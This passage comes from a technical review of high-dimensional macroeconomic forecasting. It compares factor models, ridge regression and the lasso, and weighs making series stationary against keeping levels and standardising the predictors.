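yₜ₊ₕ = α + b₁F₁ₜ + … + bₖFₖₜ + c₀zₜ + c₁zₜ₋₁ + … + εₜ₊ₕ

where the Fs are the components. For a target such as industrial production, y is its growth over the next h months and the zs are its latest monthly growth rates. For a price index, y is the change in inflation. In one version, the BIC chose up to 12 components and up to six lags of the target.

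Stock and Watson ran an out-of-sample test from January 1970, repeating the whole procedure every month. The table shows the mean squared errors of their 12-month-ahead forecasts, divided by those of an autoregression.

| Target | Factors and lags chosen by the BIC | Two factors, no lags |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Personal income | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.57 | 0.57 |
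| Employment | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Two factors alone did at least as well as the more flexible model. The ratios are imprecise. For industrial production, the ratio of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.25. Stock and Watson also estimated how much weight a combined forecast should put on the two factors rather than the autoregression. For industrial production the estimated weight was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.15, which is stronger evidence that the factors helped.

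The results for prices were different. For the consumer price index, one factor plus lags of inflation had a ratio of 0.64, but the same factor without the lags had a ratio of 1.60. A factor captures the movements that inflation shares with other series, but much of the predictable movement in inflation seems to be specific to it.

The first six components explained 39% of the variance of the 215 series, and the first 12 explained 53%. So a large part of the variation was not common to the whole economy, which is harmless if it averages out across the series. The first component mainly reflected output and employment, and the second reflected interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation.

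Estimating the factors adds error. Bai and Ng's *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* cites their 2006 proof that the regression can treat estimated factors as if they were observed, provided √n/p goes to zero as the number of months n and the number of series p grow. The paper uses 528 months and 132 series, so √n/p is about 0.17.

### Ridge regression as shrinkage of components

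Factor regression uses the first few components in full and drops the rest. Ridge regression keeps every component but shrinks the weak ones most.

To see this, replace the predictors with all of their principal components. The components are uncorrelated, and the change leaves the sum of squared coefficients the same, so the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each component. For a component with variance d² and least-squares coefficient ĝ, the task is to minimise

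d²(ĝ − g)² + λg²

and the solution is

g = ĝ × d²/(d² + λ)

Suppose two predictors have variance one and a correlation of 0.9, and their covariances with the target are 0.8 and 0.7. Apart from a scaling constant, the first component is the sum of the two predictors, with variance 1.9, and the second is their difference, with variance 0.1. With λ = 0.4, ridge regression keeps 1.9/2.3 = 83% of the coefficient on the sum but only 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the coefficient on the difference. Converted back to the original predictors, the coefficients are:

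| Method | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| First principal component only | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 |

It makes sense to shrink the coefficient on the difference heavily because it is hard to estimate. The error variance of a least-squares coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of its component, so here it is 19 times as large for the difference as for the sum.

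With more series, the common components stand out more. In the earlier example with 100 series, the first component has a variance of 101 and each of the other 99 has a variance of 1. With λ = 10, ridge regression keeps 91% of the first coefficient and 9% of each of the others. With 200 series and λ = 20, it still keeps 91% of the first coefficient but only 5% of each of the others.

De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) proved in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors* that ridge forecasts approach the best possible forecast as p and n grow, as long as λ/p goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n. The result holds even when there are many more series than months. It assumes that the factors affect series throughout the dataset and that they dominate any correlation left in the noise.

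Factor regression and ridge regression both rank components by variance, without using the target. If the useful information is in a low-variance component, factor regression drops that component and ridge regression shrinks its coefficient almost to zero. Suppose the two predictors above were the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate. Their difference, the low-variance component, would be close to the term spread. Stock and Watson reduced the risk of losing this information by including interest-rate spreads as separate series, but a forecaster can do that only for combinations already known to matter.

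In practice the weak components seem to add little. In *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012), Stock and Watson compared factor forecasts with several methods that keep more components and shrink their coefficients, including Bayesian model averaging. The factor forecasts were more accurate for most of the 143 quarterly US series.

### Similar forecasts from different predictors

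De Mol and colleagues also directly compared factors, ridge regression and the lasso. They took 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003 and made them stationary and standardised. They then forecast the growth of industrial production and the change in annual consumer price inflation over the next 12 months, fitting each model to the latest ten years of data.

The table shows mean squared errors relative to a random walk. Each method's figure comes from the setting that did best over the whole period, so all the figures somewhat overstate accuracy. The lasso kept ten predictors for both targets. The factor forecasts used ten components for production and three for inflation.

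| Target and method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, factors | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| Production, ridge regression | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Production, lasso | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Inflation, factors | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Inflation, ridge regression | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Inflation, lasso | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 |

The factor, ridge and lasso forecasts all did far better than the random walk before 1985 and worse after it. For industrial production, the correlation with factor forecasts from ten principal components was 0.93 for the ridge forecasts and 0.85 for the lasso forecasts. The ridge and factor forecasts were almost equally accurate, but the ridge forecasts were much smoother. Their variance was 39% of the variance of production growth, compared with 97% for the factor forecasts.

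The best ridge penalty for production corresponds to a λ of about 2.7 in the notation above. With this penalty, ridge regression keeps 83% of the coefficient on a component that accounts for 10% of the variance of the 131 series, 33% if the component accounts for 1%, and 5% if it accounts for 0.1%. Ridge regression therefore came close to using a few factors, which explains why the two sets of forecasts were so similar.

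The lasso's similar accuracy is more surprising, since it used only ten series. De Mol and colleagues also found that it chose different predictors at the start and end of the test, though usually from the same economic category. Some of its choices were regional housing series or data on single sectors, which economists rarely put in small models.

Correlation among the predictors can produce both results. In the example with 100 series, any ten explain 91% of the factor's variance, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Small chance differences in the sample determine which set the lasso selects.

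In the two-predictor example, the lasso gives the first predictor a coefficient of 0.60 and drops the second. If sampling error had swapped the two predictors' covariances with the target, the lasso would have kept the second and dropped the first, but its forecasts before and after the swap would still have a correlation of 0.9. The ridge coefficients of 0.43 and 0.23 would also have swapped, a smaller change, and the correlation between the two ridge forecasts would be 0.99.

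I would not treat correlation as the whole explanation, and neither do Smeekes and Wijler.

They tracked which FRED-MD series the lasso chose in 515 forecasts made 12 months ahead. If similar series were substituting for one another, the lasso should have been less likely to choose one when it chose the other. Among the housing series in the forecasts of industrial production, they found only a mild tendency of this kind. Two of the most similar series, housing starts and building permits in the Northeast, tended to be chosen together. Changes in the economy could also plausibly explain the unstable selection, and in that case a fixed list of predictors would have been a mistake.

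Many forecasters still prefer dense methods. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse methods have seen limited use in macroeconomic forecasting because the predictors move together so strongly. Giannone co-wrote both this paper and the 2008 comparison, so the two are not independent assessments.

### Combining selection with factors

A forecaster can use both the lasso and factors, for example by selecting series first and then extracting factors from those that remain. Bai and Ng call the selected series targeted predictors. They select first because the usual method extracts the same factors whatever the target is, so series unrelated to the target can add noise to the factors.

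They tried two ways of selecting series:

- **One at a time.** They regressed the target on four of its own lags and a single candidate, and kept the candidate if its t-statistic was large enough. The thresholds they tried were 1.28, 1.65 and 2.58.
- **Jointly.** They ranked all the candidates with least angle regression, an algorithm closely related to the lasso, in a version that also includes a ridge penalty. They then extracted factors from the top 30.

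Bai and Ng mainly forecast US consumer price inflation, from 1970 onwards, using 132 monthly series. Ordinary principal components were never the most accurate method, at any horizon or in any period. At horizons of six months or more, the most accurate method was consistently to extract factors from the top 30 candidates in a pool that included the squares of the series. Bai and Ng compared more than ten variants, so at least one was likely to beat ordinary principal components in each period by luck. The consistent success of one variant is therefore better evidence than the fact that ordinary principal components never came first.

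For inflation, industrial production and employment, extracting factors from 30 selected series worked better than putting the few best series straight into the regression. But for personal income and retail sales, a short list of series often did well without factors. Selecting series before extracting factors improves accuracy if many series are irrelevant to the target, but it discards useful measurements if they are all informative.

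The other option is to remove the factors first and run the lasso on what remains. Fan, Ke and Wang proposed this in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2020). With one factor, each series is

xⱼₜ = bⱼfₜ + uⱼₜ

where uⱼ is the part specific to that series. The forecaster estimates f by principal components, takes the residuals as estimates of the us, and fits

yₜ₊ₕ = α + c fₜ + δ₁u₁ₜ + … + δₚuₚₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

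with a lasso penalty on the δs only. If the target truly depends on a few of the original series, the same few δs are non-zero, so the change of variables preserves sparsity.

Removing the common factor before applying the lasso makes selection more reliable. Suppose five relevant series each equal a common factor f plus independent noise, and an irrelevant series equals 2f plus independent noise, where f and the noise terms all have variance one. For the lasso to select correctly, the sum in the irrepresentable condition has to be below 1. Here it is 1.67, or 1.05 if the forecaster standardises the series. Once the factor is removed, the remaining parts are uncorrelated and the sum is zero.

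Fan, Masini and Medeiros extended the approach in *Bridging Factor and Sparse Models* (2023). Their model contains factor regression and sparse regression as special cases, so it can use a development specific to one industry, which factor regression would average away. They also provide a test for correlation that remains after the factors are removed. The method still depends on estimating the factors well enough to separate them from the series-specific parts.

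### When correlated noise hides the factors

Smeekes and Wijler tested how much the methods depend on this separation. They simulated 50 stationary series driven by one or four factors and set the target equal to the sum of the factors plus noise. This design should favour factor models, since no small set of series is the true model. The table shows mean squared errors relative to those of principal components with the correct number of factors.

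| Method | One factor, independent errors | Four factors, independent errors | One factor, correlated errors | Four factors, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted predictors | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 1.15 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Ridge regression | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Least squares | 1.87 | 1.88 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

When the series-specific errors were independent, factors gave the best forecasts, and the lasso was almost as accurate. It kept about 20 of the 50 series, enough to approximate the factors closely. With one factor, ridge regression did worse than the lasso, which is odd because ridge is a dense method and the model was dense. A larger λ should have closed most of that gap, so the result probably reflects how λ was tuned.

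The ranking reversed when Smeekes and Wijler made the errors correlated over time and between neighbouring series, and set 40% of the factor loadings to zero. Factors still forecast better when the zero loadings were the only change, so those were not the reason for the reversal. With both changes, the estimated components captured only 41% of the variation in the true factor in the one-factor case, and 51% in the four-factor case.

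A case with two series shows how this can happen. Let x₁ = f + u and x₂ = u, where f has variance 1 and the shared noise u has variance 8. The first principal component explains 97% of the variance of the two series but only 3% of the variance of f, because it mostly measures u. A regression on both series can recover f exactly as x₁ − x₂, but factor regression drops this combination because its variance is small.

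The size of the reversal is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the change in design also raised the variance of the series-specific errors from 1 to 8, which made the factors harder to estimate regardless of correlation. Second, the ratios look too low for the published equations. With one factor, half of the target's variance of 2 is unpredictable noise, so no method should have a ratio much below 0.5. The simulations may have used less noise in the target than the equations state.

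The direction of the result is still informative, because macroeconomic datasets contain clusters of closely related series, such as regional housing permits, whose errors are probably correlated. But it is not evidence for sparsity, because with correlated errors the lasso kept about 39 of the 50 series when there was one factor and 43 when there were four, and ridge regression, which kept all 50, was just as accurate. The lasso and ridge regression both use the target to weight the series, whereas principal components are computed without it.

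## The case for making every series stationary first

Almost all the forecasting results so far come from series that researchers first made stationary. The main argument for doing so is the risk of spurious regression.

### Chance relationships between unrelated series

In 1974, Granger and Newbold showed how common spurious regression is. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one on the other. A t-test at the 5% level should indicate a relationship in about 5% of such pairs, but it indicated one in about three-quarters.

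In 2017, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated that the correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long the sample. If the observations in each series were independent over time, the standard deviation would be 0.065 for a sample of 240. Many macroeconomic series also grow, which makes spurious correlation worse, because the correlation between two unrelated random walks that both drift upwards approaches 1 as the sample gets longer.

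Series without a unit root have a milder version of the same problem. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, consider two independent first-order autoregressions. If both have the coefficient ρ, the variance of their sample correlation in a long sample is approximately

(1/n) × (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, this variance is 9.5 times what it would be for independent observations, so 240 months of data give about as precise an estimate of the correlation as 25 independent observations would.

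This becomes a serious problem for selection when there are many candidates. Suppose a forecaster has 240 months of data and 121 candidates, all unrelated to the target and to one another. If the data are independent over time, the largest of the 121 correlations with the target is typically about 0.18. If every series has ρ = 0.9, it is about 0.5, and the lasso cannot distinguish that correlation from a real one.

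Tonini and colleagues measured the effect on the lasso in simulations with 150 observations and 75 predictors, of which 10 were relevant. The table's second column comes from the formula above, and the last two come from their simulations.

| ρ | Unrelated pairs that a 5% test judges related | Irrelevant predictors kept by the lasso | Irrelevant predictors kept after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
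| 0.3 | 7% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 30.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 31.6% | 3.1% |

The filter fits an autoregression to each predictor and replaces the predictor with the residuals. If ρ were 1, the residuals would be first differences, so differencing is the extreme case of this filter. Correlation among the predictors also accounts for some of the mistakes in these simulations, but it was the same in every row, so the increase down the third column comes from persistence.

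A spurious relationship fits past data well but forecasts poorly, because the predictor's later movements are unrelated to the target's. Including the latest value of the target among the predictors removes much of this risk, since the other predictors then have to explain only what is new each month, but some risk may remain. In a second set of simulations, Tonini and colleagues found that adding lags of the target to the lasso reduced the root mean squared forecast error by 2% to 20%, while adding lags and filtering the predictors reduced it by 20% to 33%.

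### Methods built for stationary data

The lasso error bounds described earlier mostly assume stationary series. Lee, Shi and Gao (2018), in *On LASSO for Predictive Regression*, noted that few papers had studied the lasso with nonstationary data, and their own theory kept the number of predictors fixed. Theory for many persistent predictors is more recent, so a forecaster who differences every series can rely on a larger body of results.

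Unit-root predictors can bias hypothesis tests based on the lasso. To test whether one predictor matters, statisticians usually correct the lasso's shrinkage bias with an extra lasso regression of that predictor on all the others. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *LASSO Inference for High Dimensional Predictive Regressions*, point out that this extra regression is spurious if the predictors have unit roots. In the least-squares version, the coefficients converge to random non-zero values instead of zero, which contradicts the sparsity that the lasso needs. In their simulation with 300 observations, 150 unit-root predictors and 300 stationary ones, the usual correction left the t-statistics badly biased. Their solution is to apply a partial form of differencing to only the predictor being tested.

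Factor methods have a similar weakness. Onatski and Wang showed in *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021) that a few principal components explain nearly all the variation in a large set of random walks that share no factor. In the simplest case, with independent walks and shocks of equal size, the kth component's share of the variance approaches 6/(πk)², so the first component explains 61% and the first three explain 83%. By comparison, the first six components explained 39% of the variance of Stock and Watson's 215 transformed series. A forecaster who extracts factors from levels could easily mistake a share as high as 83% for evidence of strong common movement.

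I think another good argument for differencing the target is that it makes the lasso's shrinkage much safer. A heavy penalty sets every coefficient to zero and leaves only the intercept. If the target is the change in unemployment over the next h months, the forecast is then today's rate plus the average past change, which is essentially the random walk with drift, a benchmark that is hard to beat. If the target is the level instead, the forecast is the average rate over the sample. In October 2009, when US unemployment was 10%, a 20-year average would have given a forecast between 5% and 6%.

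### What differencing does to a price index

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) lists US consumer price inflation for each month of 2021, calculated as 1,200 times the monthly change in the log of the index. The table shows the index rebuilt from those figures, with December 2020 set to 100, and adds the second difference.

| Month in 2021 | Index | Log difference (annual rate, %) | Second log difference (percentage points) |
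|---|---|---|---|
| February | 100.59 | 4.07 | 1.13 |
| March | 101.11 | 6.28 | 2.21 |
| April | 101.74 | 7.46 | 1.18 |
| May | 102.42 | 7.94 | 0.48 |
| June | 103.29 | 10.11 | 2.17 |
| July | 103.76 | 5.52 | −4.59 |

Taking the logarithm makes equal percentage changes equal in size, so a 1% rise counts the same in 1960 as in 2021. It loses no information, because the forecaster can convert back.

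Taking the first difference removes the level, so the third column shows how fast prices are rising but not how high they are. It therefore can't show whether prices have moved out of line with wages or the money supply.

The second difference also removes the average rate of inflation, so steady inflation of 2% or 10% becomes a row of zeros. Prices were still rising at an annual rate of 5.5% in July, although that month's figure of −4.59 looks like a collapse.

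Differencing also shrinks slow movements and enlarges fast ones. Each difference multiplies the size of a cycle lasting P months by 2 sin(π/P), so a five-year cycle shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, while a movement that reverses every month doubles. After two differences, the five-year cycle is about 1% of its original size and the monthly reversal is four times as large.

If the series was already stationary, the extra difference mostly adds noise. Suppose inflation is a constant plus independent monthly shocks. The change in inflation then has twice the variance of inflation, and changes in neighbouring months have a correlation of −0.5 created by the differencing. This is called over-differencing, and it may affect the 33 price, money and credit series in Mei and Shi's sample that have code 6.

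It is hard to know whether code 6 is right for consumer prices. Stevanović models the first difference with an autoregressive term and a term for the previous month's shock. The estimated autoregressive coefficient is 0.86 for 1960–2020, which suggests that one difference is enough. For 1960 to January 1978 it is 0.98, much closer to a unit root.

### Deciding which series to difference

Unit-root tests rarely settle such cases because they have low power. For a stationary monthly series with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.98, where shocks halve in about three years, the standard Dickey–Fuller test rejects a unit root only about 12% of the time with 240 months of data. If all 121 predictors were like this, the tests would wrongly assign unit roots to more than 100 of them. Mei and Shi therefore prefer not to sort the predictors at all.

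Defenders of differencing can reply that differencing a series unnecessarily does less harm than failing to difference one that needs it. A stationary series stays stationary when differenced, though it becomes noisier, while leaving a random walk in levels risks spurious regression. Differencing is therefore the more cautious choice when the tests are inconclusive. Using the published FRED-MD codes also saves researchers from each running a hundred tests and ending up with different datasets.

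This reply is convincing for series that clearly have unit roots, such as stock prices. It is weaker for borderline series such as unemployment or interest rates, where the slow movements that differencing removes may help forecasts. Differencing also discards long-run relationships between levels, unless the forecaster already knows them and adds them separately, as Stock and Watson did with interest-rate spreads.

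### Short-lived predictors and a persistent target

Differencing the predictors but leaving a persistent target in levels is the most avoidable mistake. Econometricians call such a regression unbalanced. Movements in a sum of a few series fade quickly if the movements in each series do, so the sum can't follow a swing in the target that lasts for years.

An extreme example makes this clear. Suppose a target starts at zero and each month's change equals a predictor that the forecaster observed the month before:

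yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + xₜ

Suppose y changes each month by the previous month's value of x, and the x values are independent with variance one. Regressing the change in y on the previous month's x gives a perfect forecast. Regressing the level of y on the same x gives a very poor one, because after 100 months the level is the sum of 100 shocks and the latest x accounts for only 1% of its variance. The other 99% ends up in the error term.

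The equation shows why the two standard remedies work. The forecaster can difference the target as well, then add the predicted change to the latest level. Or the forecaster can keep the target in levels and include yₜ, which contains the accumulated past changes, among the predictors. Mei and Shi found that lags of the target and factors reduced the imbalance in their forecasts of US unemployment.

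The second remedy needs care with the lasso because the penalty also applies to the coefficient on yₜ. If shrinkage lowers that coefficient from 1 to 0.97 when unemployment is 4 percentage points above its average, the forecast is too low by 0.12 points. That is most of the random walk with drift's typical one-month error of 0.154 points. Smeekes and Wijler always keep recent values of the target in the model, which prevents this shrinkage if the coefficients on those values are not penalized. Differencing the target also prevents it by fixing the coefficient at 1.

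### Testing different transformations

*Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that replacing predictors with equivalent linear combinations of them doesn't change a least-squares forecast but can change a lasso forecast. Suppose a target depends on the latest change in x with a coefficient of 5. A regression on xₜ and xₜ₋₁ needs coefficients of 5 and −5, for a penalty of 10λ under the plain lasso. A regression on the change and xₜ₋₁ needs 5 and 0, for a penalty of 5λ. The two models can produce the same forecasts, but the lasso finds the relationship more easily in the second form. The choice of transformation therefore affects which relationships the lasso penalizes least.

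One proposal is to replace the lags of each transformed series with moving averages of increasing length, starting with the latest month, then the average of the latest two, and so on. This suits effects that build up over several months. If a series has an effect of 0.3 at each of three lags, a single coefficient of 0.9 on the three-month average can capture all three. Averages of monthly growth rates also measure growth over longer periods, so they restore some of the slow movement that differencing suppresses.

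Their out-of-sample test covered 1980–2017 and ten monthly US targets from FRED-MD, including industrial production, unemployment and consumer prices. All the targets were growth rates or changes. Horizons ranged from one month to two years, giving 60 combinations of target and horizon. The models included the adaptive lasso, the elastic net and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted each model to 16 sets of predictors that combined transformed series, factors, levels and two kinds of moving average.

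In 47 of the 60 combinations (78%), the most accurate forecast used levels or moving averages. This is weak evidence against relying on the standard transformations alone, because 13 of the 16 sets contained levels or moving averages, so a set chosen at random would have contained them 81% of the time.

The results for the moving averages described above are better evidence. Only 6 of the 16 sets contained these averages, yet they were in all the best models for industrial production, employment, unemployment and income at horizons of up to a year. With random forests, they raised the out-of-sample R² (the share of the target's variance that the forecasts explain) by 0.16 for industrial production three months ahead and by 0.14 for employment six months ahead. With linear methods such as the adaptive lasso, however, they more often reduced accuracy, except for inflation and the money supply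 at short horizons. Lasso users therefore can't assume they will see the same gains.

Levels helped consistently only for the M2 money stock, where the best model included them at every horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also tried adding factors extracted from levels, to capture long-run relationships. This had little effect at short horizons and generally made direct forecasts of average growth worse at longer ones, again except for M2. By contrast, replacing the full set of transformed series with a few factors improved accuracy substantially.

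How the researchers constructed the target also mattered. To forecast average growth over the next year, a forecaster can predict the average directly or predict each month separately and average the 12 forecasts. Averaging the monthly forecasts usually worked better for production, employment and income, and in some cases raised the R² by about 0.3. The researchers suggest that each month's growth may depend on a few predictors that differ from month to month. The average would then depend on all of them, so predicting it directly would be a dense problem even though each monthly problem is sparse.

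These results support transforming the series and then adding back some slower movements. They provide less evidence about targets such as the level of unemployment, because the test included no such targets.

Recent studies still begin with the standard transformations. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) makes the quarterly FRED-QD series stationary, then adds four lags, moving averages over two, four and eight quarters, and four factors with their own lags. It standardises each series using only the data available for fitting. For the lasso, ridge regression and elastic net, Stevanović uses four lags of the FRED-MD series, eight factors from the stationary versions of those series, and four lags of inflation. Neither study compares these inputs with untransformed levels, so they do not show whether transforming the series is the best choice.

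## The case for keeping levels and standardising the predictors

A forecaster who keeps every series in levels does not need unit-root tests or transformation codes. The slow movements stay in the data, and the forecaster can predict a persistent target such as unemployment with equally persistent predictors. Mei and Shi see little justification for excluding nonstationary series in advance.

A regression in levels can still be spurious unless some combination of the candidate predictors follows the target's long swings closely enough to leave a stationary error. The target's own latest value usually does this, because the changes in a unit-root series are stationary. The case for levels is therefore much stronger when the candidates include that value.

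The other obstacle is the difference in scale between the predictors.

### How scale decides what the plain lasso keeps

Take a predictor with standard deviation σ that is uncorrelated with the others. Its standardised coefficient, b = σβ, is the change in the target that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in the predictor. Written in terms of b, the plain lasso minimises

(b̂ − b)² + (λ/σ)|b|

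where b̂ is the least-squares value. This is the soft-thresholding problem from earlier, with λ/σ in place of λ. The plain lasso therefore drops the predictor if b̂ is below λ/(2σ) in absolute value. The standardised lasso has the same cut-off, λ/2, for every predictor. With λ = 0.4 the cut-offs are:

| Standard deviation of the predictor | Plain lasso | Standardised lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |
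| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.2 |

If the target is the unemployment rate, a cut-off of 20 is 20 percentage points, almost three times the rate's range between 1960 and 2019. No predictor with a standard deviation of 0.01 could pass it. The untransformed series in FRED-MD span the range in the table, so their cut-offs differ by a factor of 100 million.

A smaller λ does not help. A value of 0.004 lowers the cut-off for the smallest series to 0.2, but it barely penalises the largest series, so the lasso no longer protects against estimation error.

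When predictors are correlated, the same logic applies to the covariance between a predictor and the lasso's residuals. The plain lasso leaves a predictor out if this covariance is at most λ/2 in absolute value, and for the standardised lasso the threshold is λσ/2. Mei and Shi use this condition to explain why the plain lasso tends to select series with large standard deviations, whatever their economic content.

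Taking logs and differences also brings the predictors' scales closer together. These transformations may therefore help the plain lasso partly by rescaling the predictors, which a forecaster can do without discarding the levels.

### Why unit roots make the problem worse

Choosing better units would not be enough to fix the plain lasso, because the standard deviation of a random walk grows with the sample size, while that of a stationary series stays about the same. If the monthly shocks have variance one, the variance of a random walk around its sample mean over n months averages about n/6, so its standard deviation is roughly √(n/6).

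This affects the choice of λ, which must outweigh the chance covariances between irrelevant predictors and the errors. The table gives the typical size of one such covariance when the errors have variance one and are independent of the predictors.

| Months | Standard deviation of a random walk | Chance covariance, stationary predictor with variance one | Chance covariance, random walk | Either predictor after standardising |
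|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4.5 | 0.091 | 0.41 | 0.091 |
| 240 | 6.3 | 0.065 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 720 | 11.0 | 0.037 | 0.41 | 0.037 |

The chance covariance shrinks as data accumulate for a stationary predictor but not for a random walk. With 720 months of data, a cut-off of two standard errors requires a λ of about 1.6 for random walks, and the plain lasso then drops every stationary predictor whose standardised coefficient is below 0.8. A λ of 0.15 would be enough for stationary predictors, but most irrelevant random walks would then pass the cut-off. Dividing each predictor by its standard deviation makes the chance covariances equal, so one λ can work for both kinds.

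*On LASSO for Predictive Regression* proves a version of this dilemma for a fixed number of predictors. When some predictors are stationary and others have unit roots, the plain lasso cannot both estimate all the coefficients accurately and set the irrelevant ones in both groups to zero.

The same paper shows that the adaptive lasso can handle unit-root predictors if least squares supplies the first-round estimates. For an irrelevant random walk, the first-round estimate is of order 1/n. The paper assumes relevant coefficients are of order 1/√n, so that the predictors' growing variance does not overwhelm the target. With 240 months of data, the penalty on an irrelevant coefficient is therefore about 15 times as heavy as on a relevant one. As before, this works only when there are fewer predictors than observations.

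### Error bounds with more unit-root predictors than observations

Mei and Shi extend the error bound for the lasso to unit-root predictors that outnumber the observations. The prediction error is still at most 4λ²s/κ, where s is the number of relevant predictors and κ is the restricted eigenvalue. They had to work out how large λ must be and how small κ can become.

The derivation of λ splits the sum of products of predictors and errors into three parts, then divides the sample into blocks of months far enough apart to be almost independent. The largest chance covariance among p unit-root predictors grows only like a power of log p, and that power is close to one if dependence between months fades very quickly.

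The restricted eigenvalue is harder. With stationary data, sample covariances settle down to their true values, so κ stays away from zero. With random walks they stay random however long the sample. If there are many walks, a few will happen to move very little, which pushes κ/n towards zero. Mei and Shi prove that it falls slowly:

κ/n ≥ c/(s log p)

with probability approaching one, where c is a positive constant.

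The proof works because slow movements dominate a random walk. A walk over n months is a sum of waves with independent random sizes, and the kth slowest wave has a variance proportional to 1/k². Mei and Shi keep only the ℓ slowest waves, where ℓ is a multiple of s log p, so each predictor has ℓ independent random numbers. Known results on normal random matrices imply that these are enough to tell apart every group of about s predictors out of p. Each of the ℓ waves has a variance of at least order n/ℓ², so κ is at least of order n/ℓ, which is n/(s log p).

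This argument requires shocks to be normal and independent over time. Mei and Shi relax both conditions with a coupling, which places each sum of actual shocks close to a sum of normal ones. Wijler independently derived a bound for normal shocks, with a slower rate.

Putting λ and κ into the general bound gives the orders of magnitude below. They leave out powers of log p.

| | Lasso, independent data | Plain lasso, unit roots only | Standardised lasso, unit roots and stationary predictors |
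|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1/√n | Constant | 1/√n |
| κ | Constant | n/s | 1/s |
| Prediction error | s/n | s²/n | s²/n |
| Total coefficient error | s/√n | s²/n | s²/n for unit roots, s²/√n for stationary predictors |

Econometricians call the fast convergence of unit-root coefficient estimates superconsistency. Mei and Shi argue that it makes forecasts from levels more accurate, but their bound only partly supports this. A coefficient error of order 1/n multiplies a predictor whose standard deviation is of order √n, so the forecast loses most of the gain. The prediction error falls with n at the same rate as for independent data and has an extra factor of s. Superconsistency does reduce the error relative to the target's variance if unit-root predictors drive the target and its variance also grows.

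The omitted logarithmic factors are also large. For the standardised lasso, the bound on the prediction error contains log p to the power of at least 7. The power is 8 when dependence fades at an ordinary exponential rate, so with 121 predictors this factor is about 280,000. The theorem establishes that the method works in a long enough sample, but not whether 240 months is long enough.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

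- The target is a linear combination of a few predictors plus a stationary error. The stationary predictors have no correlation with the error, though the changes in unit-root predictors may have some.
- The shocks have tails at least as thin as an exponential distribution's, and their dependence over time fades exponentially.
- The shocks to different predictors are not almost perfectly correlated. This is doubtful for FRED-MD, which contains totals alongside their components.
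- The number of predictors may grow like any power of n, but the number of relevant ones must grow more slowly than n^(1/4), unless the shocks are normal and independent over time. With 720 months, n^(1/4) is 5.2.

The third assumption fails if the target is a random walk and its own latest value is one of the predictors. The target's monthly change is then exactly the error in the regression, so the two are perfectly correlated and the theorem does not apply.

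The theorems also set λ by a formula with unknown constants. In practice, Mei and Shi choose λ by cross-validation, as most other forecasters do, but they left open what happens in that case.

### Simulated forecasts

Mei and Shi compared the two versions in simulated samples of realistic size, with 120, 240 or 360 observations and twice as many predictors. They repeated each design 5,000 times. All the predictors' shocks had the same variance, so differences in scale came from persistence, not units. With 360 observations, 12 unit-root and 12 stationary predictors were relevant.

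The table shows the root mean squared error of one-period-ahead predictions when three-quarters of the predictors had unit roots. The oracle is least squares using only the relevant predictors.

| Observations | Oracle | Plain, cross-validated λ | Standardised, cross-validated λ | Plain, calibrated λ | Standardised, calibrated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.24 |
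| 240 | 1.07 | 2.38 | 1.23 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| 360 | 1.04 | 2.60 | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.13 |

With 360 observations and a cross-validated λ, the plain lasso's mean squared error was about six times the oracle's, against 1.3 times for the standardised lasso. More data made the plain lasso worse, as one would expect if the gap in scale between unit-root and stationary predictors widens with the sample. The plain lasso kept too few of the relevant unit-root predictors and too many irrelevant ones. It also dropped a substantial share of the relevant stationary predictors, whereas the standardised lasso kept nearly all of them.

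Mei and Shi calibrated λ by taking the median cross-validated value from 100 small samples and scaling it up at the rate in their theorems. No theorem covers the plain lasso with mixed predictors, so they used the rate for unit roots alone. With this λ, the plain lasso's errors fell considerably but remained well above those of the standardised lasso. A forecaster could not calibrate λ in this way without knowing the process that generates the data.

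In a harder design, the coefficient on one unit-root predictor was fixed at 1 instead of shrinking as the sample grew. With 360 observations and 540 unit-root predictors, the plain lasso's error rose to 5.74, while the standardised lasso's was 1.27 and the oracle's 1.06.

When all the predictors had unit roots, the plain lasso with a calibrated λ had a slightly lower error than the standardised lasso in every design. This agrees with the theory, because dividing a random walk by its standard deviation introduces a random quantity and adds some logarithmic factors to the error bound.

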